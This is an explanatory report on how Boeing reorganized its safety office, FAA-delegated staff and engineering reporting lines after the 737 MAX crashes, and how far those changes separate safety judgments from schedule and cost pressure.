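# Boeing's central safety organization and the reassignment of its engineers after the 737 MAX crashes

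## How Boeing and its FAA-delegated staff were organized before 2019

In September 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner had killed 346 people, Boeing announced that it would create a central safety organization called Product and Services Safety. It also moved its engineers out of the separate chains of command of its business units and put them under the company's chief engineer. Boeing gave new managers to its employees who approve designs and inspect aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

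All three measures concern reporting lines, the chains of managers who assign a person's work, judge it, and decide pay and promotion. Before 2019, those lines ran through the parts of Boeing that sold and delivered aircraft.

### Business units and programs

Boeing has three business units: Commercial Airplanes; Defense, Space and Security; and Global Services. Each is responsible for its own sales, costs and deliveries. Within a unit, each program develops or builds one product, such as the 737 MAX, to a budget and schedule. Functions such as legal and human resources serve all three units, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which examined Boeing's safety culture under a 2020 US law.

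Until the reorganization, Boeing's engineers and the teams that worked on the FAA's behalf reported through their own business units, as the company confirmed to FlightGlobal. The business units' engineers did not report to Boeing's chief engineer, Greg Hyslop. IndustryWeek's *Boeing Revamps Safety Oversight in Wake of 737 Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the FAA's representatives worked under managers in the aircraft program, who were more closely tied to its schedule.

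On the 737 MAX program, Boeing's old structure joined engineering tightly to program management. Michael Teal, the program's chief engineer from 2011 to 2017, was also its deputy program manager, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Commercial Airplanes also had a vice president for safety, security and compliance, Elizabeth Pasztor, who was the lead administrator of the company's work for the FAA. Boeing therefore already had a safety office with a role in approvals, but it was inside the business unit whose airplanes needed them.

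### Why a manufacturer's employees act for the regulator

The FAA must confirm that an airliner design meets the applicable safety rules, but a large project produces many technical documents and the agency's own staff is small. In 2019, about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organization, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. These counts come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other civil aviation authorities. The FAA office had two technical staff for each Boeing airliner program, some of them new engineers with limited airworthiness experience.

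Delegation lets the regulator draw on the manufacturer's experts. Congress first permitted it in the 1920s, and most of the world's aviation authorities now use it in some form. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to delegation, even of a high share of the work, provided the regulator stays engaged.

In 2005 the FAA adopted its current delegation rule, subpart D of part 183 in title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under this rule, a company that has shown competence, integrity and expertise in certification can apply for an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing's ODA, received in 2009, covers type certificates (approvals of a design), supplemental type certificates, production certificates, and major repairs and alterations.

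Boeing is both the ODA holder, to which the FAA has delegated certain approvals and inspections, and the applicant seeking those approvals. Unit members, who are Boeing employees or contractors, do the delegated work. The company's documents often call them authorized representatives. The FAA's expert panel explained that a unit member performing a delegated function is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. As the holder, Boeing must give unit members enough authority and keep conflicting duties and other interference from affecting their delegated work.

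To get a design approved, the applicant first *shows* through tests, calculations and analyses that it meets a rule. The FAA, or a unit member acting for it, then *finds* that the design does. This finding is a meaningful check only if the person making it is free to decide that the applicant has not shown compliance.

### One approval, step by step

Two FAA letters from early 2019 document a case involving lightning protection for the 787's fuel tanks. The U.S. House of Representatives printed both in the record of a hearing that October.

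The process began with a certification plan, in which Boeing listed the applicable rules, how it would show compliance, and the documents it would deliver. The central rule here was a special condition, a requirement the FAA writes for a particular design. It called for at least two independent and reliable lightning protection features in each area of the structure. Boeing could do without this redundancy for a given feature only if it met other requirements, including showing that the combined probability of fuel vapor igniting because of any non-redundant feature was extremely low. A separate "issue paper" recorded the calculation method that Boeing and the FAA had agreed on.

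Boeing then changed the design, removing copper foil from certain areas. It revised its safety assessments and sent two of them to the FAA for approval on February 13, 2019.

On the standard reply form, the FAA could leave the review to Boeing's unit members, approve the documents itself, or reject them. On February 22 it rejected them because Boeing had left some non-redundant features in one lightning zone out of the sum. Boeing had read the issue paper as exempting those features, and the FAA called that reading incorrect. In the same letter, however, the FAA delegated approval of the corrected documents to the responsible unit members at Boeing and asked only for a copy with their signed forms.

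Boeing appealed three days later. The two sides met on February 27, and on March 1 the FAA accepted Boeing's position. It said that the issue paper's wording could reasonably support Boeing's reading, and that both sides had applied the method that way since the 787's original certification. It closed the matter and left the finding of compliance with the unit.

After FAA specialists and Boeing had disagreed about what a safety rule required, the remaining finding was left to unit members, who were Boeing employees. Their managers at that time worked in the business unit that wanted the approval. The letters contain no sign that anyone pressured the unit members, and Boeing may well have been right about the issue paper.

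### The 737 MAX

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than its predecessor's and sat in a different position, which affected how the airplane handled. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explained that Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It relied on a single sensor and acted without any command from the pilot.

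On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. According to preliminary accident reports summarized by IndustryWeek, wrong sensor readings on both flights set off MCAS, which repeatedly forced the plane's nose down.

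Boeing's commercial aims for the MAX led to several decisions that affected pilots' ability to cope. From 2013 Boeing's leaders planned for a MAX that airline pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and in 2014 the company advertised it that way, years before the FAA had ruled on training. DeFazio and Larsen, the House members who led the congressional investigation, wrote to their colleagues that Boeing officials had told the FAA at least twice that MCAS did not need to be in the pilots' manual or training. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that, because the draft manual lacked information about MCAS, the FAA board that sets training requirements was not fully aware of the system and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn.

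The program also sought an exception from a newer rule on cockpit alerts, which would have required a modern display that ranks faults for the crew. In June 2012 a Boeing employee presented a plan for avoiding the rule, in a presentation later obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The employee warned of considerable cost and schedule risk if Boeing had to comply, and asked for help from finance staff on how to structure the "cost story" and for "buy-in" from the authorized representatives. Programs ordinarily consult unit members early about whether a proposal is viable, but under this plan the program also had to secure the agreement of people who act for the FAA. The FAA granted the exception. Some experts told reporters that the newer display might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both accidents.

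The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and Boeing disputed the general charge. Edmund Giambastiani, the retired admiral who led the board's own review in 2019, told Bloomberg that his group had found no competing requirements that compromised the MAX's safety. He also said the board had not asked his group to look into the accidents.

The FAA relied heavily on Boeing for information about MCAS. Boeing first designed the software for high-speed maneuvers and later extended it to low speeds, but did not update its certification plans and some of its safety documents to match. Its engineers rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". An internal Boeing document in the hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives describes simulator tests of a runaway stabilizer at the edge of the flight envelope. Pilots typically reacted in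 about four seconds, but a reaction slower than ten seconds made the failure catastrophic. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the detail and important assumptions were in internal documents of this kind, and that the summary arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design.

Delegation made the problem worse. The FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans, and it delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated those too. The reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

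The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported "signs of undue pressure" on unit members, which it thought might come from conflicting priorities. The House committee was harsher, finding multiple instances in which Boeing employees with FAA authority had failed to alert the agency to potential problems, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. These criticisms point to different remedies: protection for employees who stay silent out of fear, and perhaps a different job for those who have come to share the program's view.

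### Boeing's 2016 survey

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification and before either crash, Boeing surveyed its unit members about undue pressure. By November 28, 523 people had responded. A whistleblower later gave slides of the results to the House committee. The slides do not include a response rate, but if the delegated organization already had about 1,500 people and all of them received the survey, about a third responded.

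| Statement in the survey | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I understand the process for reporting undue pressure | 97% |
| I understand what is and is not undue pressure | 93% |
| I encounter situations where I perceive potential undue pressure | 39% |
| I have experienced undue pressure beyond my direct reporting structure | 24% |
| I am comfortable raising potential undue pressure with my management | 90% |
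| ... with the Safety and Airworthiness office | 92% |
| ... with the ODA administrators | 90% |
| I am confident the process will effectively address the issue | 82% |
| I am concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure | 29% |
| The FAA treats me fairly and professionally | 98% |

The 39 percent figure became the best known. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote that these employees believed they had experienced undue pressure, but the questionnaire's statement concerned situations of *potential* pressure. Some respondents also complained that the form offered no neutral answer, which may have raised or lowered the figure. Of the 39 percent, 20 percent had encountered such a situation once, 65 percent a few times, 11 percent several times and 4 percent frequently. About 6 percent of all respondents had therefore encountered it several times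 or more. The problem is smaller than the 39 percent figure suggests, but still serious in a group whose whole purpose is independent judgment.

The 24 percent who reported pressure from outside their direct reporting line matter more to the question of who should manage unit members. Respondents commented that concerns often stemmed from more senior managers, while direct managers tended to understand the rules. Replacing a unit member's immediate boss would not have stopped an executive elsewhere in the program from pressuring that person. Respondents also cited workload and schedule. They singled out the 787 and Boeing's services business as areas of concern, so the survey is weaker evidence about the MAX than one would expect from its timing.

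Boeing acknowledged another cause in its slides. Many unit members were also the company's subject matter experts, and in that role they helped write showings of compliance. Programs turned to senior engineers to develop new and less costly methods of showing compliance. Problems arose when a unit member had to develop a proposal for the applicant and then approve it for the FAA. The Senate Commerce Committee recorded the same complaint from a Mr. Kucera, who had to test General Electric engines on the FAA's behalf while preparing them to pass.

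The slides advised managers to assign the showings to somebody else and to consider a reporting structure independent of the program. People inside Boeing had therefore suggested the idea behind the 2019 change almost three years earlier, though managers were free to ignore it. The only firm commitments were to define undue pressure better, revise training, and introduce a new tool for tracking complaints. When members of Congress raised the survey in October 2019, Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, cited the 97 percent who understood how to report pressure.

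The FAA also looked into the matter, interviewing about 50 unit members between August 2016 and January 2017. According to Boeing, it found no case of undue pressure that the company had failed to address. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, however, mentions FAA interviews that led to a finding on undue pressure and a corrective action. The two accounts may refer to different rounds of interviews.

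### Four ways a manager can influence a safety judgment

Besides threats, Boeing's definition of undue pressure included giving unit members conflicting duties, allowing them too little time, using salary planning to bully them, and "shopping" for a unit member who would agree with management. This definition and the MAX record suggest four ways a manager can influence a safety judgment: making the decision, setting pay and shaping careers, controlling information, and controlling staff and budget.

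The most direct way for a manager to override a safety concern is to make the decision himself. In June 2018 Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, wrote to Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program, that the workforce was exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading people to bypass established processes. He recommended temporarily halting the production line. Pierson recalled telling Campbell at a meeting in July that the military would stop in such conditions, and Campbell replying that the military "is not a profit-making organization". Boeing kept raising the production rate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that these production problems contributed to the crashes, but the case shows that Pierson could only warn the executive responsible for deliveries, who had the authority to decide. For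 a delegated finding, the law gives that authority to the unit member, so a manager who dictates the result breaks the rules.

Power over pay and careers is less visible, because a manager can use it without mentioning the approval. In the 2016 slides, Boeing warned against annual goals that measured unit members by how much they helped the applicant. The 29 percent who feared consequences if they reported pressure were worried at least partly about this kind of power. A new reporting line changes it more directly than the other three, because a different manager then writes the appraisal.

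Before 2019, engineers who did certification work reported to Boeing managers, who relayed the results to the FAA, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. A member of Boeing's delegated organization who had a difficulty first had to try to settle it within that organization. Company guidelines allowed members to contact FAA engineers directly only on technical matters, to clarify a method the FAA had already documented, and members then had to submit a summary of the conversation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought these layers might keep concerns from reaching the FAA.

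Whoever controls staff and budget determines how much checking can be done and who does it. A manager can assign the reviewer most likely to agree, or keep a careful one busy with other work. Respondents in 2016 named high workload itself as a source of pressure. A unit member may have the legal right to refuse to sign but lack the time to read the analysis closely enough to decide whether they should.

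## The central safety organization and its powers

The plan for a central safety organization came from Boeing's board. In April 2019, a month after the second crash, the board set up a committee under Edmund Giambastiani to review how the company designed and developed its airplanes. Boeing (2019) published the committee's recommendations on September 25, and five days later Dennis Muilenburg announced how he would carry them out.

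### What Product and Services Safety received

Until then, teams in several business and operating units had each handled part of product safety. Boeing (2019) made Product and Services Safety responsible for:

- investigating cases of undue pressure
- investigating product safety concerns that employees raised anonymously
- the Accident Investigation Team, which assists official investigators after a crash
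- the safety review boards, which judge whether a reported problem threatens safety
- the ODA for the whole company

The board had also recommended transferring the teams that certified military aircraft and those responsible for mission assurance on space and launch systems.

Boeing's 2016 survey had revealed that unit members faced pressure from outside their own reporting lines, and the power to investigate undue pressure mattered most in these cases. An investigator in the central organization could question an executive at Commercial Airplanes without working for that executive's business unit. Boeing announced no power for the investigator to discipline the executive.

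Elizabeth Pasztor, who had led the safety office inside Commercial Airplanes, became the first head of the new organization. She reported to Greg Hyslop, the chief engineer, and to the Aerospace Safety Committee, a permanent board committee created that August. Giambastiani chaired the committee, and its other initial members were Lynn Good, head of the utility Duke Energy, and Lawrence Kellner, a former head of Continental Airlines.

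Hyslop had staff and a daily role in engineering, so he could act on a problem himself. The directors could question the chief executive, and the board could dismiss him, as it did with Muilenburg in late 2019, but they could not run an engineering review. The committee gave Pasztor access to people who outranked everyone with a delivery target. Muilenburg did not say whether Hyslop or the committee would set her pay and her organization's budget.

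The committee also gained some influence over executives' pay. From 2019, the board's compensation committee had to consult it when assessing executives' safety performance. However, the FAA's expert panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of the annual incentive award for 2022.

### From the chief engineer to the chief executive

In January 2021 Boeing put Product and Services Safety inside a larger Chief Aerospace Safety Office and appointed Mike Delaney, a long-serving engineering executive, to run it. The Star's *Boeing names Mike Delaney as chief aerospace safety officer* (2021) listed the office's other parts as a safety analytics team, the Global Aviation Safety System program, and the Confident Travel Initiative, Boeing's pandemic campaign to reassure passengers about cabin air.

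Delaney joined the company's executive council. He reported to Hyslop and was accountable to the Aerospace Safety Committee, according to Bloomberg News' *Boeing Creates Chief Safety Officer Job in Wake of Max Crashes* (2021). Pasztor, who had been the liaison to the board until then, continued to lead Product and Services Safety. The company's top safety job therefore became more senior, and Product and Services Safety moved down a level in the organization.

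In the same year, Boeing separated the teams that administered the ODA and analyzed airplane safety from both its design engineers and its business units. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2022* (2022) described the whole office as separate from day-to-day business operations. That was accurate for the business units, since nobody who sold or delivered airplanes managed the office, but the safety office and the designers still reported ultimately to the same executive.

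This arrangement continued under Hyslop's successor, Howard McKenzie. When McKenzie took over in March 2023, Boeing gave him oversight of "all aspects of safety" (Boeing, 2023), and Dave Calhoun, then chief executive, named Delaney among the people who would lead the engineering function with McKenzie. The expert panel reported in February 2024 that the office was still part of that function.

The main reason for having Delaney report to the chief engineer rather than a business-unit manager was that the chief engineer had no sales to make. But the chief engineer was responsible for the company's designs, so if Delaney had concluded that a design was unsafe, he would have been telling his own superior that the superior's department had made a mistake. Delaney also had access to the board committee and could have raised the problem there, if he was willing to.

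The reporting line had changed by March 2025, when Don Ruhmann succeeded Delaney. FlightGlobal noted at the time that Ruhmann reports to the chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, and UK Aviation News' *Boeing appoints new chief aerospace safety officer* described this reporting line as part of the post.

The public record does not show exactly when or why the move happened, only that it came within 13 months of the expert panel's report. None of the panel's 53 recommendations called for it. Ruhmann did not mention it in his opening message to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), where he called the office "independent" from its founding in 2021. During those 13 months, Boeing was responding to the January 2024 accident in which a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and it also changed chief executives. Either could explain the decision, but that is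 a guess.

The new reporting line puts Ruhmann at the same level as the heads of the business units, and he no longer has the awkward position of reporting to the chief designer. It also makes him directly dependent on the executive who answers to shareholders for deliveries and profit. He remains accountable to the Aerospace Safety Committee, according to his Boeing biography, *Don Ruhmann*.

### The internal auditors

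In February 2024, a month after the door plug accident, Boeing moved the Internal Audit team from Commercial Airplanes' quality organization to the Chief Aerospace Safety Office. Boeing wrote in its *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) that it did this to make the team more independent. Until then, the auditors had belonged to the business unit whose factories they audited.

Boeing then expanded the team. Tom Sciortino joined the company in late 2024 to lead it. In January 2025, the auditors began unannounced product audits at five Commercial Airplanes sites, in addition to the scheduled ones. In these audits, the auditors check whether products meet their technical requirements.

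The safety office had previously depended heavily on other people to report problems. Having its own auditors let it inspect factories directly, which gave it more control over the information it received. Boeing said the audits were meant to reveal systemic problems that might call for better processes, and did not mention any authority for auditors to halt work when they find a defect.

### What happens to a safety report

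Most reports about airplanes in service begin outside Boeing. For example, an airline mechanic finds a cracked part, and the airline tells Boeing. FAA rules require Boeing, as the holder of the design approval, to report certain kinds of failure, including significant defects in an airplane's primary structure.

Boeing handles such events under its Continued Operational Safety Program, which it and the FAA formally agreed on in 2005. Staff first decide whether an event belongs in the program. If it does, an internal safety review board considers it, and Boeing reports it to the FAA. Brian Knaup, an FAA manager, testified that the company submits about 4,000 reports a year, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). About half are potential safety issues, and between 50 and 100 lead the FAA to issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect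 or repair an airplane.

The 2019 reforms involved more senior people in safety reviews. Boeing's board recommended that all safety and potential safety reports go to the chief engineer for review. Muilenburg said that senior executives, including the chief engineer and the chief executives of the business units, now led the safety review boards.

By the time of its 2022 report, Boeing was holding weekly safety reviews. The heads of all three business units attended, along with the chief engineer, program and function leaders, and members of the FAA. If all 4,000 reports passed through these meetings, they would average about 77 a week. Executives could discuss only a few at length and would have to rely on how their staff had sorted the rest.

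Boeing published a list of the people who attend the review but not a rule for how they make decisions. If the 2019 arrangement still holds, the chief engineer and the heads of the business units lead the discussion. This can help because a business-unit head who accepts that a problem is serious can fund the repair immediately. But that person is also responsible for the unit's costs and deliveries, so the review is not fully separate from the interests that the new organization was meant to balance.

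The chief executive can presumably overrule everyone else in the company. Under Boeing's safety management system, its procedure for finding hazards and controlling risks, he is the "accountable executive", with ultimate responsibility and authority for safety performance. He and the chief aerospace safety officer report independently to the Aerospace Safety Committee. A safety officer who is overruled can therefore take the matter to the directors, but Boeing has not explained whether the committee can reverse a decision or must persuade the chief executive to do so. The FAA can issue a directive regardless of what the review concluded.

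In 2023 Boeing added a second set of bodies, called SMS Boards, inside the programs and functions that design, build and support airplanes. They look for risks in their own areas and can escalate them to the chief executive and the board committee. Boeing said it wanted to deal with problems from the bottom up.

The FAA's expert panel was dissatisfied with how Boeing's old and new safety systems fitted together. Boeing's procedures kept the work of the older safety review boards separate from the new safety management system, and employees told the panel that the new system was not supposed to disturb the old one. The panel recommended that Boeing identify where the two overlapped or conflicted. Until Boeing did so, people working in one system could miss a pattern visible in the other.

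The crash of a UPS cargo plane in November 2025 showed how much depends on the first judgments about a report. The plane, an MD-11, lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and the crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. Fatigue had broken both of the metal lugs that attached one end of the engine's support to the wing.

In September 2007 a maintenance company found a fractured bearing and a cracked lug on another MD-11. Boeing's safety review board concluded that this was "not a safety issue". It reasoned that a failed bearing would not break the joint, that a second lug would hold if the first one failed, and that routine inspections would catch the damage. Melanie Violette, an FAA technical adviser, testified that information about the actual crack had not entered the process and that the outcome might otherwise have been very different.

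The ruling came 12 years before Boeing created Product and Services Safety, so it cannot count as a failure of the new organization. Boeing has since tightened the procedure, which in 2007 allowed it to group similar events together. Scott Hirsch, who is responsible for fleet operations at Commercial Airplanes, testified that the company would now open a separate case for each event and would report the early bearing failures to the FAA.

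But the reforms did not lead anyone to re-examine the old conclusion. Aviation Week reported that the accident investigators found three more bearing failures from June 2020 onward, none of which prompted a new safety case. Nobody had told Boeing or the FAA about the latest, in December 2022. A meeting of senior executives can only help with a problem that somebody has recognized and reported, and here the engineering assumption that made the problem look harmless had been in the files for years.

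### Whether the office can stop work

Boeing's announcements and safety reports describe the Chief Aerospace Safety Office as reviewing, investigating, auditing and overseeing. They do not mention a power to stop a design, hold back a delivery or refuse a production increase, though the company's internal procedures might include one. The expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, but nondisclosure agreements prevented it from publishing proprietary information.

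The available evidence suggests that the office's role is advisory, though it can take a disagreement to the top of the company. The chief executive has ultimate authority over safety. Lauren Rosenblatt's *Meet the Boeing engineer tasked with reviving the reputation for safety* (September 2025) reports that Ruhmann described the next stage of his team's work as getting its improvements to "the people who own the products" so that they could do something differently.

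The office has some practical leverage over new designs. Its engineers produce safety analyses that Boeing needs before an airplane can be certified and enter service. If those engineers decline to call a design safe, the program has a serious problem even without a formal veto. Unit members can also refuse to make a finding of compliance, but the office itself does not have that power.

The office has less obvious leverage over the factory, and the best example is the decision to build more 737s. A faster rate leaves less time to do each job and correct mistakes. Edward Pierson warned of this danger from the 737 factory in 2018.

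Several years later, the company used a formal risk model, which Ruhmann explained in an early 2026 Aerospace America interview, *Don Ruhmann, Boeing’s chief aerospace safety officer*. His office and the 737 program modeled how a change in production rate would affect each process involved in delivering an airplane. His office then examined the barriers meant to keep factory defects from reaching the fleet.

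The model applies a general method from Boeing's safety management system. A team lists the bad outcomes a change might cause, assesses them, and adds controls where the risk is too high. A control can be an extra inspection, clearer instructions, or a different way of producing a part. In 2024, Boeing also committed to applying the method whenever its measures of safety, quality and factory health approached or exceeded their limits.

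This is a considerable improvement on 2018. People outside the program helped assess the risk, and they considered the whole production process, which is more reliable than depending on a manager to raise concerns by email. Still, the program helped build the model, and Ruhmann called evaluating the barriers "the key to getting to rate". He did not tell the magazine what result would have led Boeing to abandon or delay the increase, or who would have made that decision. An analysis meant to find a safe way to reach a target is useful, but it is not an independent decision about whether to pursue that target.

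Boeing also had no clear rule for when it had to do such an analysis. In February 2024 the FAA's expert panel found detailed procedures for assessing product safety decisions, but none for determining which business decisions affected safety or how to evaluate them. A production increase is a business decision that clearly affects safety. The panel recommended that Boeing write the missing procedures, and the company reported in 2025 that its actions in response to the panel were all complete or substantially underway. Even a good procedure would only guarantee an assessment, without giving anyone the authority to block the decision.

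### Showing and finding under one executive

The office had slightly more than 1,200 staff in early 2026. Ruhmann told Aerospace America that they included all the safety engineers who do the analysis needed to certify an airplane. Those engineers lead three main kinds of assessment. In a functional hazard assessment, they consider what would happen if each function of the airplane failed and how severe the consequences would be. In a system safety assessment, they examine whether a system as designed meets the safety requirements that follow from those hazards. In a particular risk assessment, they examine events that can damage several systems at once, such as a fire or a bursting tire.

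The applicant uses these analyses to help show compliance. The hazard rating Boeing's engineers gave MCAS was one such judgment. The safety engineers now work for an executive outside the program, which should make it easier for them to choose a more severe rating when it would delay the program and raise its costs.

However, the office has also housed the people on the other side of the process. In February 2024 the ODA unit was part of Boeing Regulatory Administration and Airworthiness, an organization inside the Chief Aerospace Safety Office. Rosenblatt reported that Ruhmann still managed the delegated program in September 2025. His company biography does not list the ODA among his responsibilities, but it lists Product and Services Safety, which has overseen the ODA since 2019. The office therefore probably still has both roles, although the most recent direct confirmation is from 2025.

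The 2021 restructuring did little to address this conflict. It moved ODA administration and airplane safety away from the designers but left both under the chief aerospace safety officer. Boeing separates the work mainly at lower levels. Since a reorganization completed in 2023, unit members have reported to leaders of engineering disciplines. The office administers the delegation and handles complaints about interference, while other managers supervise the unit members' ordinary work.

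The staff numbers are consistent with such a division. The ODA unit had more than 1,000 people in 2024, and the whole safety office had about 1,200 in 2026. If the office directly employed most of the unit, it would have had few people left for safety analysis, audits and accident investigation.

Boeing has also created the role of ombudsperson, a neutral adviser unit members can go to with concerns about their work. The ombudsperson reports to the chief aerospace safety officer, and so is not independent of him, but also reports to the board's safety committee twice a year. Those reports to the board would matter most if a unit member complained about the safety office itself.

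If a unit member rejects a hazard assessment by one of Ruhmann's engineers, Ruhmann is responsible within Boeing both for the quality of the assessment and for protecting the person who rejected it. He may also be hearing from a program that cannot proceed until the engineer and the unit member agree. The law gives the decision to the unit member, and the FAA can take the matter over, so the arrangement does not let Ruhmann approve his own engineers' work. But schedule pressure can now reach him through his own department.

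Boeing could reduce the conflict by having a separate executive, with a reporting line to the board committee, administer the ODA. It could also return the safety engineers to the design organization, but then the office would have to rely on analyses by people it did not manage. The first option would preserve more of what Boeing gained in 2019.

### Safety chiefs from the programs

Ruhmann joined Boeing in 1989 and spent most of his career developing commercial airplanes. He was chief project engineer of the 787 from 2020 to 2024. Just before taking over the safety office, he was vice president of development programs at Commercial Airplanes, where he oversaw program management for new versions of existing airplanes, from the first offer to customers through certification and entry into service. His responsibilities included the newest 737 MAX models and the 777-9.

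He sees his old and new jobs as "very complementary". He told Aerospace America that a program chief engineer is the one person responsible for the integrity of an entire airplane, and that the chief aerospace safety officer has similar responsibility across all of the company's programs. This makes sense, because someone who has certified airplanes knows where an analysis is likely to be weak and which of a program's assurances to question further. Engineers may also take an objection more seriously from someone who has done their job.

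The opposing concern is that such a person may have absorbed the programs' way of thinking and may have to judge decisions he made or approved. Bloomberg News pointed out a similar overlap when Boeing appointed Delaney, who had headed engineering at Commercial Airplanes from 2010 to 2016, during much of the MAX's development. In April 2024 Boeing appointed Chris Ferguson, a former astronaut and the retired director of its Starliner spacecraft program, as deputy safety chief for human spaceflight, a job that includes Starliner.

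The 777-9 was still going through certification in early 2026, and Ruhmann's engineers were leading its safety analysis. He had overseen the airplane's development until the previous March, so he might find it harder than a newcomer to accept that an early design choice had been wrong, especially if a change would delay the airplane further. Nothing in the public record suggests that he has handled any such question badly.

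An experienced engineer from another manufacturer, or from a Boeing program unrelated to the airplane under review, could bring much of the same knowledge without reviewing their own decisions. Boeing could also have another executive decide disputes about airplanes that the safety chief used to manage. Neither FlightGlobal's report on the appointment nor Boeing's biography of Ruhmann mentions such an arrangement.

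## Moving engineers under the chief engineer

In September 2019 Boeing put its 50,000 engineers into a single organization under Greg Hyslop, the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. The move affected roughly 40 times as many people as now work in the safety office. Boeing (2019) announced new reporting lines rather than new jobs, and most engineers kept working on the same airplanes.

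Before the move, many engineers in the business units reported to the business leader for the airplane model they worked on, according to KSJD's *Boeing report to include overhaul of safety procedures* (2019).

Boeing already had some engineering leaders outside the programs. In 2010 it appointed vice presidents for particular technical fields, who reported to both the company's central head of engineering and the engineering head of the commercial or defense business (Boeing, 2010). They advised programs and took part in important design reviews. When Mike Delaney ran engineering at Commercial Airplanes, he had a vice president for "Engineering Functions" and separate chief project engineers for the 777 and 787, according to an email published in HeraldNet's *Boeing to make changes to engineering leadership*. The 2019 reform gave every engineer a reporting line to headquarters, which a few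 vice presidents had already had since 2010.

Boeing's board wanted the chief engineer to concentrate on engineering and leave new technology and tools to another senior leader. John Goglia, a former member of the US accident investigation board, told FlightGlobal that the plans were an improvement but that Boeing still had "an awful lot of work to do".

### Who decides what

Companies call this kind of structure a matrix. A manager in the engineering function looks after each engineer's skills and career, and the program that needs the work also gives the engineer direction. The FAA's expert panel used the term "matrix organization" for Boeing in one of its recommendations.

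In a matrix organization, much depends on how the two sides divide the manager's powers. Boeing's 2019 announcement did not say who would rate engineers, set their pay, fund their hours or settle their disputes. Later documents cover some of these points, and the rest is inference.

The program most likely assigns the daily work, because its chief engineer is responsible for the integrity of the whole airplane. The center has more influence over who is available to do it. From August 2021, Hyslop's deputy, Lynne Hopper, ran workforce planning and managed engineering talent across all the business units, according to AIAA's *Lynne Hopper*. She also led the office of the functional chief engineers, who each head a technical discipline across the company. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Greg Hyslop* says that Hyslop "partnered" with the business units' engineering leaders, which suggests that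 he negotiated with them more than he gave them orders.

An engineer's supervisor in the engineering function writes the appraisal and influences pay. The FAA's expert panel reported that engineers who act for the FAA have their pay, career path and annual assessment controlled by their company supervisors, and the same is probably true of other engineers. For engineers in the union, the contract also limits supervisors' influence over pay. *Boeing takes a friendlier approach with latest union contract for engineers* (Catchpole, 2020) reports that in February 2020 Boeing offered to replace its formula for raises with guaranteed minimums of 4.5 to 5.5 percent a year through 2026. A guaranteed raise leaves a manager less room to punish someone through pay.

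Boeing's public documents do not explain who pays for engineering hours. Since each business unit is responsible for its own costs, hours spent on the 777X probably count against the 777X budget.

Engineers can now take a technical dispute up through the engineering function to the chief engineer. If he and the head of a business unit disagree, only the chief executive is senior to both. In its public descriptions of the realignment, Boeing does not say that the chief engineer has final authority over a design.

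### A hypothetical flaw in the 777X

In a hypothetical case, an engineer on the 777X recalculates the loads on a metal fitting in the wing and finds that it could crack after 8,000 flights, when the program had assumed 30,000. A stronger fitting would need a new fatigue test and delay certification by six months. The program manager prefers to certify the existing fitting and have airlines inspect it every 1,000 flights. This proposal is reasonable, since inspection is a normal way to control cracks. But the fitting is hard to reach, and the engineer thinks mechanics will miss a crack.

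The 777X program would have good reason to resist a delay. Its first model, the 777-9, was still uncertified in October 2026. Boeing could not begin one group of flight tests because a certification plan for an engine seal was incomplete, and some testing could extend into 2027, according to Airways' *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification*.

Under the old reporting line, an engineer's objection would have gone up through the program and then through Commercial Airplanes. In a program organized like the 737 MAX, the chief engineer would also have been deputy program manager, and so would have judged the objection while sharing responsibility for the schedule. Boeing's chief executive would have been the first person above the dispute who did not work for Commercial Airplanes.

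The new reporting line is an improvement because the company's chief engineer can take up the objection first and argue it with the head of Commercial Airplanes as a fellow member of the executive council. But the program manager still runs the schedule and can propose inspections instead of a redesign, and the chief executive still decides if the two executives cannot agree. Under either reporting line, a unit member could refuse to find that the fitting complies with the rules.

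The move changes **pay and careers** the most. Before 2019, the manager who wrote the engineer's appraisal worked for people who needed the certificate. Now that manager works for the chief engineer. The program keeps some indirect influence because an engineering manager who sees little of the engineer's daily work will naturally ask the program about it. A program manager can then describe the engineer as slow or difficult without mentioning the fitting.

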